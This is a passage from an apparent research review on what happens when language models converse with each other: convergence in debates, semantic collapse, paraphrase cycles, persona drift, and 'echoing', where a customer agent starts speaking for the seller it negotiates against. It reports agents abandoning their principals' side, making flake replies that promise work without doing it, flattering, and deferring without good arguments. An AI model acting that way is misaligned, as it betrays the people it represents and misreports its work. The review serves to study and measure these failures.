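| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair contraction | 1 − ‖m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub>‖ / ‖s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>‖ | 1 − 2.69/4 ≈ 33% |
| Partnerward pull on A, α<sub>A</sub> | (m<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>)·(s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>) / ‖s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>‖² | 4/16 = 0.25 |
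| Partnerward pull on B, α<sub>B</sub> | The same, with A and B exchanged | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Dominance of A over B | α<sub>B</sub> − α<sub>A</sub> | −0.125 |
| Off-axis drift of A | ‖(m<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>) − α<sub>A</sub>(s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>)‖ / ‖s<sub>B</sub> − s<sub>A</sub>‖ | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Off-axis drift of B | The same, with A and B exchanged | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Model A moved a quarter of the way towards B, and B moved an eighth of the way towards A, so B was the stronger influence. The gap along the line shrank by 37.5%, from 4 to 2.5. The contraction is slightly smaller than that because the models also drifted upwards by different amounts. A's largest movement was in a direction unrelated to B's usual endpoint.

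Across the 17 pairings in the main results, mean contraction was 23.6%. The pairings differed a great deal:

| Pair | Contraction | Stronger influence, with dominance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4o mini, 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | GPT-4o mini, 0.245 |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Claude Haiku, 0.484 |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32.2% | Claude Haiku, 0.507 |
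| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Claude Haiku, 0.538 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Gemini Flash, 0.332 |

Of the seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was pulled least towards its partners (0.266 on average), and each of its five partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them. The gap with Qwen was only 0.042, though, which is within the margin of error. Nemotron moved a long way towards Haiku, yet the two ended almost as far apart as in self-play. A model can therefore shift its partner without the two becoming much more alike.

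The results also depend on how they are averaged. The 23.6% figure comes from computing contraction separately for each topic. Averaging each model's endpoints over all topics before measuring the distances raises contraction to 44.0% and changes the dominant model in 7 of the 17 pairings. Ko and Geiping base their claims on the topic-by-topic figures because averaging first cancels out much of the variation between topics.

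### Traits that spread and stances that don't

To learn what these distances correspond to in the text, the researchers used a language model to score every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. For each trait, they took a model's average score with a given partner and subtracted its average score in self-play. A positive difference means the model showed more of the trait with that partner than with a copy of itself.

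Haiku spread meta-commentary, or remarks about the conversation itself. In self-play it scored 0.331 for this on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen, the next highest, scored 0.116. The scores of Haiku's partners rose by about 0.15 on average. Flattery spread from Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, whose partners' flattery scores rose by 0.08 to 0.12. Grok reduced its partners' agreement by 0.28 from their self-play level, on a scale from −1 to 1.

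In a debate about banning phones in schools, meta-commentary spreads from one model to the other. Haiku points out that the debate has turned into joint problem-solving and asks whether the two have tested their consensus or are only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite, which habitually praises its partner, calls this a "critical metacognitive insight" and begins to examine the conversation too. In a debate on school uniforms between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini, neither model raises such an objection, and they end up repeatedly thanking each other for their commitment in nearly the same words.

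The debates generally became friendlier. Between the opening and closing turns, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, the share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. But the models' answers to a questionnaire suggest that they had not talked each other into a shared opinion.

After every turn, each model rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. When no sides were assigned, Grok leaned towards support and Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Grok's messages could also become similar to its partner's in the embedding space while their stances remained far apart.

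### Problems with the debate results

Ko and Geiping call GPT-4.1 nano especially malleable because it had the highest average pull, at 0.665. But it appears in only one pairing, with GPT-4o mini. Both are small OpenAI models, and their styles may be similar enough for one to easily adopt the other's. This pairing doesn't show whether nano would also yield to Grok. The other six models were all paired with each other. Grok and Qwen appear twice, so the 17 entries cover 16 distinct pairs. Their two entries agree fairly well, with Qwen dominating by 0.227 in one and 0.264 in the other.

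The "endpoint" is also just the message at which the script stopped. The conversations were still moving away from their opening topic at turn 20, so they might have moved further if they had continued. In self-play debates, Haiku tries to interrupt a pattern in the conversation in its late messages, and Opus's late messages include "Stillness shared" and "Here." These sound more like conversations that continued after the subject was exhausted than like final positions on New Year's resolutions.

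The embeddings mix style with content. Subtracting the topic average removes what all messages about zoos have in common, but not the difference between a message on breeding programmes and one on ticket prices. Two models in the same debate are usually discussing the same detail at turn 20, while their self-play endpoints come from separate debates that may have moved on to different details. Some contraction would therefore appear even if neither model adopted any of the other's style. A second embedding model produced broadly the same results, but it presumably mixes style and content too.

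The pull measure is biased upwards because a single self-play message supplies both the starting point and one end of the line, so random variation in that message tends to count as movement towards the partner. If we scored a second self-play run as though it were a debate with another model, the average pull would probably be above zero. The bias should be larger for models whose endpoints vary more between runs, so it could distort the ranking. The researchers repeated some self-play debates with new seeds and could use those runs to estimate the size of the bias.

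They made a similar check for off-axis drift, which averaged 0.817. When they replaced each endpoint from a mixed debate with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic, they still got 0.752. A change of topic alone therefore produces more than nine-tenths as much drift. The difference is statistically clear but small, and gives little support to the idea that two different models reach endpoints together that neither would reach in self-play.

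The evidence that Haiku spreads meta-commentary is stronger than any single measurement of its pull, because the trait scores don't depend on this geometry. However, a model judge assigns these scores and may have its own biases.

### A thousand rounds

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations among three instances of the same model. The instances talked without a topic for 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran three of these conversations for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They embedded the text of each block of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance from the first block.

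The distance from the start of the conversation rose early and then levelled off. It averaged only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, although the models kept using new words. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length covered a wider range of meanings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so vocabulary alone would make that conversation seem much more varied than it was.

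Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, such as mixing different models, adding more speakers and inserting random material every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of meaning while keeping the text coherent. The range also levelled off when a single model read its own output, so this effect doesn't require a partner. The spiritual talk of some Claude models didn't require one either.

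Different models still ended in partly different regions, and a classifier could usually tell which model had written a late passage. This supports Ko and Geiping's account over a much longer period. But all runs in the basic experiment started from the same topic-free set-up, and runs that stay near a shared starting point also stay near one another, even if nothing draws them together. Showing attraction requires runs that start in different places.

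### Telephone-game chains

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models, much as players pass on a whispered message in the telephone game. They started from 20 human texts that differed widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Each chain used one model and one instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each of 50 steps, a fresh instance of the model applied the instruction to the previous instance's output. They tested six models, with five chains per text and instruction.

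They then asked how much the end of a chain depends on its beginning. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it started. If s is 1, initial differences survive in full. Applying the line again predicts what another 50 steps would do, and after k blocks of 50 steps the value is

x<sub>k</sub> = L + s<sup>k</sup>(x<sub>0</sub> − L), where L = I / (1 − s)

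As long as s lies between −1 and 1, the second term shrinks towards zero and the value approaches L, the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose the fit for length gave I = 300 characters and s = 0.4. The position would be 500 characters and the strength 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after 50 steps and to 580 after 100. A text of 200 characters would grow to 380 and then to 452 over the same steps.

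Every combination of model, instruction and property had such a fixed point. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and quickly fell to almost nothing. Looser instructions leave more room for a model's habits, which fits the finding that Claude Opus 4 reached spiritual talk more often in free conversation than when it had a task. The position of the fixed point also depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

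The test for an attractor is lenient, because a slope of 0.95 would pass even though the chain's starting value had lost little of its influence. The formula also assumes a single fixed point, but positivity in the two Llama 3 models split into two peaks, which a straight line can't represent. Perez and colleagues checked their method by estimating the fixed points from the first ten steps and comparing them with the texts after 50 steps. They judged the match by eye and found it good.

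This experiment has a great advantage over Ko and Geiping's debates because it began with a wide range of values and measured how much of that range remained. Its disadvantage is that the models don't converse. Each model sees one text and no history, and the four numbers don't measure what the text is about.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had a model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording mostly alternated between two versions. In one example about the filibuster, a procedure for delaying votes in the US Senate, the model called it a "safeguard" that keeps a majority from "dominating" the minority in rounds 7 and 9, but used "protection" and "overpowering" instead in round 8.

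They measured this with a 2-periodicity score, which compares each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) × Σ<sub>i=3…M</sub> d(T<sub>i</sub>, T<sub>i−2</sub>)

T<sub>i</sub> is the text after round i, and M is the number of rounds. The edit distance d between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle has τ = 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.83.

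The cycle occurs because a paraphrase has to mean the same as its source but look different, and the text one step before the source already does both. Wang and colleagues tested this by also giving the model that earlier text and requiring the new version to differ from both. The cycle then took three steps instead of two. Repeated translation back and forth also cycled, as one would expect of any task that the next step can undo.

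The researchers also tried to disrupt the cycle. Alternating between four different models did not break it. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures weakened the cycle but did not remove it until the text became nonsense. The normal procedure favoured stable cycles, because at each round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random reduced the periodicity.

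Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also studied paraphrasing, but found that it settled into one stable cluster without alternating. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared spellings, while Tacheny compared embeddings, which are nearly the same for two sentences with the same meaning. Whether a loop counts as settled or cycling therefore depends on the measure. Tacheny also had the same model negate a text repeatedly, which produced no stable cluster, so whether the loop settled depended on the instruction.

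### Clusters without a loop

*Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) uses the term "attractor state" in a different sense. Bricknell fed 1,000 existing conversations into DeepSeek V3 and ended each with the same request for the model to feel into the part of itself that was "most alive right now". The embeddings of the answers formed five clusters under several clustering methods.

A simple classifier could predict an answer's cluster from the input conversation alone, with a kappa of 0.505 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and these account for a cluster of "sensual" answers. When Bricknell repeated the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash, that cluster was missing.

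This dependence on the input is a reason to doubt that the clusters are attractors, since a strong attractor makes the starting point matter less. The model also gave only one answer per conversation, which Bricknell did not feed back to it, so there was no loop. A commenter added that the request itself may create the clusters and suggested trying a very different one, such as asking the model to describe its processing state. If the clusters then disappeared, they would reflect how DeepSeek V3 answers a question about feelings rather than states it tends to enter.

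### Is "attractor" the right word?

In mathematics, a system has a state and a rule that produces the next state from the current one. A set of states is an attractor if the system approaches it from a range of starting points, stays there after arriving, and returns after a small disturbance. For a marble in a bowl, the attractor is the state of rest at the bottom. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl can also stay still, but a small push makes it roll off and it doesn't return. So to test whether a system at rest has reached an attractor, someone has to disturb it and see whether it returns.

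In a conversation between two models, the state is the whole transcript plus both sets of instructions. The transcript grows with every turn, so the state never recurs, even if the messages repeat word for word. If the state is defined as only the last message, or its embedding, it can recur, but the same message may then get a different reply because the history behind it is longer. The next state also depends on the script that runs the conversation. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) points out that the experimenter decides whether new text replaces the old, is added to it or becomes part of a dialogue, so the loop consists of both the model and this rule. An attractor found in one set-up may not exist in another with the same model.

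Paraphrasing comes closest to the definition. Its state is a single text, many different sentences lead to the same kind of cycle, and the cycle survives small edits. The telephone-game chains show that differences at the start fade, but they don't show what happens after a disturbance. Maiti and colleagues' loops started from varied sentences and persisted once they began. However, each conversation repeated its own phrase, and nobody interrupted a loop to see if it would resume.

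For debates and free conversations, the evidence covers little beyond recurrence. Ko and Geiping say they use the term by analogy. Their models return to similar regions when the debate is repeated, but returning after a disturbance is a separate property. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026), Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim removed all randomness from a committee of models, so that exact reruns were identical. Slightly rewording the scenario without changing its meaning still made the discussions diverge and often changed the final recommendation. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) also distinguishes reproducibility from stability.

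An attractor can exist despite this sensitivity. In chaotic systems, neighbouring paths separate quickly but stay within the same bounded region. Similarly, two conversations could use quite different words and both end in thanks and emoji. Researchers could test this by inserting a blunt question about train times at turn 30 of a conversation that has reached its usual ending, and letting the conversation run for another 50 turns. The term "attractor" will fit in its mathematical sense if the models answer the question and drift back to the same ending, and if this happens from many openings and after many kinds of interruption.

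## Losing the assigned role and giving way to the partner

Two models talking without a task have only the role of assistant. When a prompt gives one of them another role, such as a buyer, a patient or an opponent of some proposal, researchers can check whether it still plays that role ten turns later. People who connected chat models to each other in 2023 found that it often didn't.

### CAMEL's list of failures

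In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) connected two copies of GPT-3.5 and had one give instructions to the other. A person supplied an idea and two occupations, such as developing a trading bot, with a stock trader and a Python programmer. The model playing the trader then gave one instruction at a time until it considered the task done. To produce conversations in bulk, the researchers also had a model invent the roles and tasks. With 50 roles on each side and ten tasks per pair, this gave 25,000 conversations.

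Each system prompt is written as if the model's partner were speaking. The programmer's prompt defines who "you" and "I" are and then includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The trader had to begin its messages with "Instruction:" and send a special marker when the task was complete. The programmer had to begin its messages with "Solution:" and end each one by asking for the next request.

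These rules address four problems that the researchers had run into. In role flipping, the programmer starts giving instructions and the trader carries them out. The programmer can also merely repeat the instruction it received, or send a "flake reply", which promises to do something without doing it. The two can also get stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye. Some pairs noticed that they were in such a loop but still couldn't leave it.

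The script ended a conversation as soon as the programmer gave an instruction, so we can't tell from the dataset whether a pair would have recovered from a flip. *Under the Surface* (2024) describes detecting flips in these conversations by searching for "Solution:" in the trader's messages and "Instruction:" in the programmer's. This search is easy to run and repeat, but it only checks the format, so it would miss a programmer that gave orders under the heading "Solution:".

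Models also thanked each other endlessly in *MARG* (2024), a system in which several models review a scientific paper together. Its script checks for duplicate messages and tells the model not to repeat them. In other cases, a person may be keeping an apparent loop going. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days, but it later emerged that a user had stepped in every few messages to make them write more.

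### Customers who talk like sellers

Shekkizhar and colleagues gave their two speakers conflicting goals, whereas CAMEL's speakers shared one, so a model that changed sides could cost the person it represented money. Their scenarios were hotel booking, car sales, supply-chain purchasing and a medical consultation, which involved no sale. They paired 22 customer settings (a model plus a level of reasoning effort) with three seller settings, which gave 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations.

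The researchers used GPT-4o to detect echoing. Given a complete transcript and a description of both roles, it identified whether a speaker had taken over the other's role and, if so, which speaker and in which message this first happened. The researchers analysed only the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed deal. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of a sample of 150.

On a further sample, GPT-4o as judge flagged echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other model judges flagged it in 38% to 46%. Because the rate depends on the judge, the differences between customer models are more reliable than any single rate.

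Echoing rates varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, depending on the setting. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply-chain deals. GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%, and the two Llama 3.1 models, which are much smaller and older, averaged about 10%. Most models echoed less in medical consultations than in sales, although Llama 3.1 8B reached 30% as the patient.

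Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly. Models that used reasoning echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't. Their rate was practically the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. But GPT-5 reasons and rarely echoed, so the average is a poor guide to any particular reasoning model.

Some of the private reasoning suggests what went wrong. One Gemini 2.5 Pro customer planned a polite closing message because "the user", meaning the hotel, wouldn't care about its utility score. Another wrote that the user wanted it to book a room. Both seem to have mistaken their negotiating partner for the person they were serving, which is what "user" means in ordinary chats.

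### One booking in detail

In one hotel conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the customer and GPT-4o the hotel. The hotel offers late checkout for another $20, bringing the price to $160. Gemini replies as if it were the hotel, instead of accepting, refusing or haggling. It says "I've saved that offer for you", tells GPT-4o which room it will get, and asks whether it can help with anything else. The hotel confirms the booking at $160.

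The customer scores points for price and three more for late checkout. At $140 without late checkout, it would have scored 10 points for staying under its $150 limit. At $160 with late checkout, it loses 10 points on price and gains 3. The booking still counts as a success, even though the customer ends up 17 points worse off than at $140.

Echoing and negotiating badly are different failures, and the reported rates measure only echoing. Blaming the bad deal on echoing doesn't fit the other published examples. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper presents as a customer who kept its role, objected that $170 was pushing its budget and then agreed to $175 with breakfast. If its limit was also $150, it did worse than the customer who echoed. In a car sale, a customer began speaking as the dealer and offered to include a backup camera for a total of $35,000. The seller had just asked for $36,000 but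 accepted, so this customer echoed and still got a lower price.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it tended to start near the end, when the seller was confirming the deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model follows its instructions less closely as the conversation grows, a version of the attention-decay hypothesis. The closing stage may also contribute, because phrases like "you're all set" are common then and easy to copy. In one transcript, after the hotel books the room, the customer repeats the confirmation back to the hotel and says it looks forward to welcoming the hotel. Testing longer negotiations, with the confirmation at different points, would show whether length or the closing stage matters more.

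### Is echoing an artefact of the prompt?

The researchers tested three descriptions of the customer's identity. The shortest only named the role, the second added the customer's intentions, and the third also told the model that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed above 60% with all three. The researchers conclude from this, and from the spread of echoing across models and settings, that a poor set-up does not fully explain it.

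However, the three versions differ only in their opening sentences. In all three, the hotel customer's prompt includes the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which is an instruction for a hotel. This weakens the case that the hotel customers abandoned clear instructions, though it doesn't explain the echoing in car sales or medical consultations.

Changing the reply format reduced echoing more than changing the identity text did. The model had to fill in two fields, one describing its role and one containing its message, and the script forwarded only the message. Echoing fell to 9% in a test of 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet customers. The researchers left out the Gemini 2.5 models because they had trouble combining tools with structured replies. One of those models had the highest echoing rate, 70%, so the 9% shouldn't be compared with that figure.

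Another remedy failed. Every few turns, the script added a statement of the model's identity to the end of that model's last message in the history. The models copied the statement into their replies. One model playing a customer confirmed a reservation as if it were the hotel, asked if it could help with anything else, and added under a separate heading that it was a customer agent.

### SPASM and the labels on the history

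In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) changed only the format in which each model received the conversation so far, and their human readers then found no echoing. A "client" with a worry, such as how to manage savings, talked to a "responder" who played an ordinary person. They tested all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. For each pairing, they ran three conversations with each of 50 personas and stopped them at 20 messages.

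In the first format, both models receive one transcript with fixed labels. In the second, the script stores the true speaker of every message and relabels the history before each reply, so that a model always sees its own messages as "self" and the other's as "partner". The words and their order don't change. The table illustrates the difference with messages adapted from one of their conversations, assuming that the fixed labels treat the client as the user:

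| Message | Fixed labels, for both models | Client's view | Responder's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client: I'm overwhelmed by financial planning | user | self | partner |
| Responder: start by working out your goals | assistant | partner | self |

With fixed labels, the model writing the client's next line receives the responder's advice as its own earlier output, so it gives more advice. In the actual conversation, the client asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

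In conversations with fixed labels, the client's model had the largest effect on how often echoing occurred. Depending on the pairing, human readers found echoing in 57–82% of these conversations when the client was GPT-4o-mini, and in 9–41% when it was one of the other two models. They found no echoing in conversations with relabelled histories.

A model judge flagged echoing in 3–24% of the relabelled conversations, which conflicts with the finding of zero. On a sample with fixed labels, 97% of the conversations the same judge flagged did contain echoing. But the published accuracy figures imply that about 86% of that sample contained echoing, so few conversations could be wrongly flagged. The figures also imply that the judge wrongly flagged roughly one in seven of the conversations without echoing. That false-alarm rate could account for most of what it flagged after relabelling.

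The paper is inconsistent about how people checked the zero. The main text says that they read every relabelled conversation, but a table caption says that they checked those the judge had flagged. If the caption is right, they could have missed some echoing, though probably not enough to change the overall result.

Luo and Laban also measured persona drift. At intervals, they asked the model playing the client, outside the conversation, about its values, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. They compared the embedding of each answer with the embedding of the answer it gave before the conversation. Relabelling reduced the drift but didn't remove it, so a client that has stopped talking like the responder can still become less like the person in its prompt. For DeepSeek's answers about motivation, relabelling made no reliable difference.

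### Does SPASM contradict the echoing study?

Shekkizhar and colleagues' published code suggests that they did not use badly labelled histories. This matters because *SPASM* shows that such histories can cause as much echoing as they reported, so their results could otherwise be largely an artefact. To insert the identity statement, the code searches a model's history for the last message labelled "assistant" and treats that message as the model's own. So the study apparently used the role swap, which does the same job as *SPASM*'s relabelling, and the customers still echoed.

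The two results are compatible because wrong labels can cause echoing even if correct labels don't always prevent it. The remaining difference may come from the roles. A hotel clerk offers help and confirms requests, much as a chatbot does, whereas *SPASM*'s responder was instructed to be casual and avoid long advice. The models and reply lengths also differed. Running the hotel task with both history formats would show how much the labels contribute to echoing there.

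Labels can also cause a model to misidentify its own messages. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent posted on Discord, a chat service that tagged its messages with its user ID. The agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself.

### Reminders during the conversation

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared ways to remind a model of its persona. The model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a strong and a moderate version of the persona. DeepSeek always played the friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student.

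After every four turns, four model judges rated those turns on 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 54 points. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

- a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt
- the complete persona text again
- a new instruction from another model, which compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and told the student what to show more or less of

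The first two came either on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, or whenever the score had moved by more than about four points. The third came only in response to drift.

| Reminder | Timing | Average score, first to last rating | Slowing of the decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 to 7.6 | None |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
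| Complete persona | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona | After drift | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder worked no better overall than following a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. The median conversation needed five short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when the strong and moderate personas were analyzed separately.

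The percentages leave out the early part of the conversation. Without reminders, the score dropped by roughly 8 points between the first and second ratings, before any reminder could have an effect. Even with specific instructions, most of the loss happened in that interval. An obvious next step is to start reminding the model after its second or third message.

The script added each reminder to the model's history as a user message marked as coming from the system, then removed it after one reply. This avoided the copying that spoiled the identity statements in the hotel experiment. The effect was also brief. On the fixed schedule with the complete persona, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 across those without one, which include the early drop. Yet five scheduled reminders worked hardly better than three.

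The 87% figure needs some caution. The specific instructions targeted the same 18 items that the judges scored, so the model may have learned what to display without being a more convincing student. The instructions also used the student's own score at the first rating as the target, whether or not that score matched the persona well. Leins and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A third problem is that some of the decline may be what a real conversation would show, since a student who has already told a friend about the lost homework has less reason to mention it at turn 24.

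The friend in this experiment only listened and asked questions. The student's persona faded, but the student didn't adopt the friend's, so this was persona drift rather than echoing. A model can therefore lose its role even when its partner doesn't challenge it.

### Four ways to seem sycophantic

When a model ends up agreeing with its partner, readers tend to call it sycophantic. Suppose a prompt tells a model to hold that pizza is better than sushi, and its partner prefers sushi. By the end, the model sounds as if it has come round. At least four things could have happened:

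- The model praised its partner's taste but kept its own opinion. This is flattery.
- The partner made a good argument, and the model conceded.
- The model favours sushi whenever it has no persona. Its assigned opinion wore off and the default returned.
- The model lost its role and began to make the partner's case as though it were its own.

Flattery is a form of sycophancy, but the other three needn't be. There is also plain deference, in which a model gives way even though its partner has offered a bad argument or none at all. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a false claim that the model would otherwise have rejected, and treats praise as a separate behaviour. For example, a model can tell someone "You are fantastic" and then correct their arithmetic.

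*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise is about what the user has produced, and suggests that sycophancy often takes the form of overrating someone's work without any change of position. Similarly, in Ko and Geiping's debates, flattery spread between partners whose stated opinions could stay far apart. A single sycophancy score doesn't separate flattery from changes of position. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) objects to such scores because two models with the same score may need different fixes.

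### Separating the partner from the default opinion

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's change of opinion comes from its partner. They assigned each of two copies of a model an opinion on one of 12 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2. The statements covered topics from the shape of the earth to pizza and sushi. The models exchanged arguments for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both models for their opinion, then removed the question and answer from the history so that the measurement didn't affect the conversation.

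Their model of the change adds up several pulls. Without the fading of each pull over time and two other terms, it is

change in x<sub>i</sub> = α(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>) + β(b − x<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the speaker's opinion, x<sub>j</sub> is the partner's, and b is the opinion the model tends toward on that topic. The number α is the strength of the pull toward the partner's opinion, and β is the strength of the pull toward b.

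Suppose a speaker is at +1, its default is −1, α is 0.2 and β is 0.3. With a partner at −2, the partner's pull is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 and the default's is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6. The speaker moves down by 1.2 and appears to have given in to the partner, although half of the movement comes from the default. With a partner at +2, the pulls are +0.2 and −0.6, so the speaker again moves down, by 0.4, away from a partner on the same side of zero. Either conversation alone is ambiguous, so both are needed to detect the default.

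For most of the six models tested, the model's default opinion was the strongest influence and the partner came second. Two other influences, a tendency to agree with any statement and a pull towards the first speaker's opening view, were usually weaker. Opinions settled after one or two rounds. To detect the tendency to agree, the researchers also asked about the negation of each statement, since a model that agrees with both isn't expressing an opinion on the subject.

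The researchers also changed the default directly by training copies of one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages about climate change, with a different level of agreement for each copy. The opinions that conversations converged on shifted accordingly. This is stronger evidence than the fitted equation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the outcome changed too. They also noticed that some models didn't express the assigned opinion even before the conversation began. A study that measures opinions only at the end would count this as giving way.

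*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses a simpler version of the same idea. A simulated user plays a neutral person, someone who agrees and someone who disagrees. If the tested model reaches the same verdict with all three, the paper attributes the verdict to the model's own bias. If the verdict changes to match the user's position, the paper attributes it to sycophancy. The second inference isn't quite sound, because the user also argues, and a model that changed its mind for good reasons would match the user too.

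### Good arguments and bad ones

Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, argue that models in multi-round debates don't simply conform. Their groups of agents consistently moved towards agreement, but the agents more readily accepted opinions that were more favourable to the statement under discussion.

Selective acceptance rules out blind conformity, but it doesn't show that the agents weighed the arguments, since the tendency to agree with any statement would produce the same preference. Logical fallacies also influenced the agents significantly, so many of their concessions were not to good arguments. An earlier version of the work, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), reports that agents running on Llama accepted almost any opinion at high rates, so their acceptance, at least for that model, seems hardly selective.

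Researchers have to vary the argument while keeping the partner's opinion the same to identify a concession to a good argument. The partner could give a sound reason, give a fallacious one or merely repeat its view. If the model changes its position only after the sound reason, it has conceded to the argument. If it changes its position equally after all three, it is either deferring to the partner or returning to its default, and researchers can distinguish these by repeating the test with a partner that holds the opposite opinion.

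The designs that separate the four cases look like this:

| Possible explanation | What to vary or measure | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Score praise separately, and ask for the model's opinion outside the conversation | Praise rises but the opinion stays put |
| Concession to a good argument | Give sound, fallacious and empty arguments for the same opinion | Only sound arguments move the model |
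| Return to the default opinion | Use partners on both sides, and ask the model without a persona | The model ends near the same opinion whoever the partner is |
| Loss of role | Give the speakers different goals and private facts, and check whose interests each message represents | The model speaks or acts for its partner |

Researchers should run the same experiments on several models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) points out that they can't attribute a pattern to a particular model rather than the experimental setting unless they change the model and keep the protocol the same.

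Loss of role is the hardest change to distinguish from a return to the default, because a model has a default manner as well as default opinions. A model playing a hotel customer that starts offering help may be copying the clerk or returning to its default role as an assistant. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that models playing customers echoed their partners more than models playing sellers did. They suspect that post-training is responsible, since it prepares models to serve customers rather than play them. That explanation fits a return to the assistant role at least as well as copying.

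One of the *SPASM* conversations also supports this. The responder had instructions not to sound overly supportive or therapeutic. By the fourteenth message, the client, who was supposed to need help, was telling the responder "You've got this" and "I'm here for you". Luo and Laban count this as adopting the responder's role, but the client sounds more like a chatbot than like the responder described in the prompt.

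Researchers could test whether a model playing a customer is copying its partner or returning to the assistant role by giving it a partner unlike an assistant, such as a curt private seller who never offers help. If the customer turns curt and defends the asking price, it is copying the seller. If it asks the seller whether there is anything else it can help with, it has returned to the assistant role.

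## Why conversations drift: evidence from training and model internals

A transcript often can't show whether a model is copying its partner or reverting to patterns it learned in training. So some researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Others compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training.

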